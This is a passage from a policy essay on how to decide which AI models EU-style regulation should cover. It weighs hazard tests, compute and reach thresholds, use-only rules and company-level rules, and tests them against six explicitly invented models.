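The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes already takes a technology-neutral approach, since it has no compute threshold and depends on whether the output is foreseeable and the safeguards are adequate. A legislator could extend the same test to other listed harms, such as cloning a voice without consent. Small companies would struggle to tell which safeguards are adequate, so a regulator would need to publish examples for each harm and keep them current.

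### Getting information to the people who use the model

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to give companies that build on it the information they need. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains how duties like this follow from who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who is able to act. The developer controls the training data and the design, while the business using the finished system decides who is subject to it and whether a person checks the result.

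That reasoning also applies to models that aren't general-purpose. Meta controls DINOv3's training data whether or not DINOv3 passes the Commission's test. A neutral version of the duty would apply to anyone who supplies a pretrained model for others to build on. It would cover encoders, speech recognisers and the transaction models that banks buy, and nobody would have to count tasks or FLOP.

*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) goes further, arguing that a developer who sells a model for a high-risk use such as hiring or medicine should hand over the model itself, along with documentation of the data and training. A customer who holds the parameters can test the model as often as it likes, remove parts of it and retrain it, whereas one who pays for each request over the internet has a reason to test as little as possible. Engler would apply this rule to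 every pretrained model used for a high-risk purpose, so the law wouldn't need to define general-purpose AI.

Engler thinks a customer that has the model can take on all the legal duties, which seems optimistic. A bank with the parameters of a transaction model could test it much better than it can now, but the parameters alone wouldn't show which payments the supplier left out of the training data. Hospitals could run more checks like those that exposed the Epic sepsis model's flaws, but most have no research team to do so.

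Engler's proposal does nothing about deliberate misuse, and he admits that it probably makes misuse slightly worse, because a model that moves between companies is harder to keep away from people who make deepfakes. The proposal therefore suits encoders and predictive models much better than voice cloners. A simple duty to disclose a model's data, error rates and known faults doesn't have this drawback.

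### The case for regulating uses instead

Wang and colleagues argue that legislators should mostly give up on regulating the model itself. Some of their premises are much more convincing for language models than for image, voice and predictive models.

A technology-neutral rule starts with what AI systems have in common. Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one set of rules can cover them. But a general-purpose model might screen tenants and also write children's stories or computer code. These uses raise different worries, and each has its own law and its own experts, so a rule for the model as a whole has no common purpose.

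Image and voice generators have a hazard that is common to all their uses. A voice cloner can impersonate a stranger whether its owner sells it for audiobooks, dubbing or advertising. The premise of a common hazard is strongest for language models, which model-level rules now concentrate on.

The next premise is that legislators then fall back on size and compute, which are poor proxies for harm. A compute threshold can miss a bot that spreads misinformation but took little compute to build, and catch a harmless climate model. Measures of capability and reach are less crude, though Wang and colleagues also count benchmarks as unreliable proxies, and DeepSeek R1's result supports their view. But the information duty needs no proxy, because it depends only on whether a company supplies a model for others to build on.

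They also worry about evasion, citing the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can give crops similar traits with comparable or greater risks. An AI developer could likewise design around a definition. The example is a good argument against listing techniques or modalities, but not against a model-level rule based on hazards.

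Another premise is that a lending model is easier to test than a general-purpose model. Evaluators can check a lending model against past loans with known outcomes, using the kind of applications it will receive, and others can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single right answer to check against. Its behaviour also changes with each customer's prompts and fine-tuning, so evaluators can learn little about harm in a particular workplace by testing the model alone.

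The evidence on non-language models partly supports this. Transcription models invent text at very different rates on different recordings, and DINOv3 does well on some medical scans and badly on others. But many of these models are easier to test than chatbots. A recording has a correct transcript, so a developer can publish error rates for silence, noise and different groups of speakers, even if no single figure predicts the rate in a particular hospital. Whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph also depends very little on where the customer works.

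Finally, they argue that responsibility is hard to assign. The developer of a single-purpose system usually works with the customer and can foresee what may go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't, and courts are reluctant to blame the maker of something with many lawful uses, such as a telephone, for what people do with it. Fine-tuning makes this harder because it changes the model itself, so a court can no longer separate the supplier's part from the customer's.

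Wang and colleagues don't exempt suppliers from responsibility, since suppliers are few and keep control of the models they release. They describe predictive systems as single-purpose and note that developers rarely adapt an existing model because building a new one is simpler, but Visa's transaction model and Epic's medical one suggest that this is changing. A company that sells a transaction model to banks can also easily foresee that some of them will use it for lending.

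Their conclusion leaves more room for model-level rules than "regulate uses" suggests. They accept technical rules if three conditions hold together:

- neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

One of their examples is a requirement that image generators have filters against sexual pictures of real people. The harm is immediate, large-scale and cheap to cause, so acting afterwards comes too late. They admit, though, that people can still get round existing filters. By the same reasoning, a consent check for voice cloners would probably qualify, because fraud law deals only with the callers the police can find. A protein model that could help design a pathogen meets the severity test but, on present evidence, does not clearly meet the plausibility test.

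Regulators would also consider every step between a person's intention and the harm, not only the model. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a design. A government can screen orders for dangerous biological materials whatever software the buyer used. In a voice scam, a bank that delays a suspicious transfer may prevent more harm than any rule on voice-cloning tools.

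For generators, their position differs little in practice from a hazard-based model rule. The two differ more over encoders and speech recognisers. No single error from such a model is catastrophic, and there is always a hospital or manufacturer to regulate, so on a strict reading of the conditions the supplier would have no duty. But the hospital can't repair the model, and the supplier may be the only party able to notice that forty customers have reported the same fault.

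### Regulating the company

A law could also target the developer as an organisation and apply to all its models once its revenue, spending or number of users passes a threshold. The American frontier laws already do part of this with their $500 million revenue threshold.

Regulating companies rather than individual models handles some awkward cases well. A recommender that a platform keeps retraining has no clear start or end as a model, but the company stays the same. Some safeguards, such as the size of the safety team, protection against theft and the procedure for reporting incidents, also belong to a company more than to any model. A safety team of two or three people is a problem whether the company's next product generates text or pictures.

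A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI models are. Röttger and colleagues reject employee numbers and revenue as measures of reach because even a small company may serve many users. A nudification site may have a handful of staff, and a start-up can sell voice cloning for a few dollars a month. A revenue threshold could miss both, yet it would cover a supermarket chain that uses a large model to predict milk sales. A threshold based on spending on AI training would fix the supermarket problem, but it would bring back the weaknesses of compute thresholds, measured across a company instead of a single model.

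Company-based rules therefore seem best suited to organisational duties, such as incident reporting and security. They can't replace duties on dangerous products, which have to apply to small developers too.

### Six invented models under five rules

The differences between the candidate rules are easier to see with concrete cases. The six models below are invented, and so are their numbers.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Monthly use | Main hazard |
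|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | 10^24 | 40,000 doctors and court clerks, who record 10 million people | Invented sentences in records |
| Voice cloner | 10^21 | 300,000 customers | Fraud |
| Image generator | 5 × 10^23 | 3 million users | Sexual images, forged evidence |
| Recommender | 10^22 | A billion viewers | Harmful posts spread widely |
| Weather model | 10^24 | 30 national weather services | A missed storm |
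| Protein model | 10^24 | 5,000 researchers | Help with designing a toxin |

Judging a rule's errors requires a view of which models it should cover. Suppose a duty on the developer makes sense if the developer can reduce a serious harm that the model's users can't easily prevent. That covers the transcriber, the voice cloner, the image generator and the recommender, and the protein model if tests show that it would really help. It leaves out the weather model, because forecasters check its predictions against the actual weather every day.

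The rules are:

- today's EU test for a general-purpose model, meaning more than 10^23 FLOP, one of the listed outputs and a wide range of tasks;
- the same test without the list of outputs;
- a reach rule that covers any model with at least a million direct users a month;
- a hazard test that covers any model from which a listed harm is foreseeable and reproducible;
- a use-only rule that imposes duties only on systems for the AI Act's high-risk uses.

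| Model | EU test today | Without the list of outputs | Reach | Hazard test | Use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | No | No | No | Yes | Only inside a listed product, such as interview scoring |
| Voice cloner | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Image generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommender | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weather model | No | No | No | Depends on wording | Only if it helps run something like a power grid |
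| Protein model | No | Possibly | No | Depends on tests | No |

The EU test doesn't wrongly include any of these systems, but it misses the transcriber, the voice cloner, the recommender and perhaps the protein model. It covers the image generator, but only imposes duties on documentation and copyright. It doesn't require testing for sexual images, though another article of the Act covers such images.

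Dropping the list of outputs changes little. The transcriber and the weather model still fall outside the rule because each does one job, and the voice cloner and the recommender still fall outside it because they used too little compute. The protein model might now qualify, since researchers use such models for many purposes, and an encoder like DINOv3 would be more likely to qualify. The list of outputs therefore matters less than the requirement to perform a wide range of tasks. If legislators removed that requirement too and relied on compute alone, the rule would cover the transcriber, the image generator, the protein model and, wrongly, the weather model. It would still miss the voice cloner and the recommender.

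Because the reach rule counts only direct users, it covers only the image generator. Counting everyone for whom or about whom a model produces an individual result would add the recommender, which has a billion viewers, and the transcriber, which records 10 million people. The voice cloner would still not be covered, although its customers might call many more people than there are customers. A reach rule would also cover some harmless models, such as one that colours old family photographs for five million users.

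The hazard test does best on this list, but the two uncertain answers show its weaknesses. A missed storm can kill people, so a test based only on foreseeable deaths would cover the weather model. Legislators could avoid this by listing specific hazards, such as impersonation, false entries in official or medical records, and help with weapons, but they would then miss any hazard they hadn't thought of. The answer for the protein model depends on expert tests that may not exist yet, and a developer needs to know whether a law applies before paying for them.

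The use-only rule does worst, partly because the AI Act's list doesn't include feeds, image generation or most transcription. A longer list would help with the transcriber and the recommender but not the voice cloner, because providers don't declare fraud as a use. Other laws would punish the fraudster, and Wang and colleagues would expect those laws to handle most such harm, but the company that sold the tool without checking consent would have no duty.

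A company rule with a $500 million revenue threshold would probably cover the recommender's owner and, if the other developers were small, none of them.

No single trigger sorts all six models correctly, but a short list of hazards combined with a duty to inform customers comes close. The hazard list would cover the voice cloner, the image generator and, after testing, the protein model. The information duty would cover the transcriber, and EU platform law already deals with the recommender. The weather model's supplier would only have to tell the 30 weather services how it trained and tested the model, which they would probably want to know anyway.
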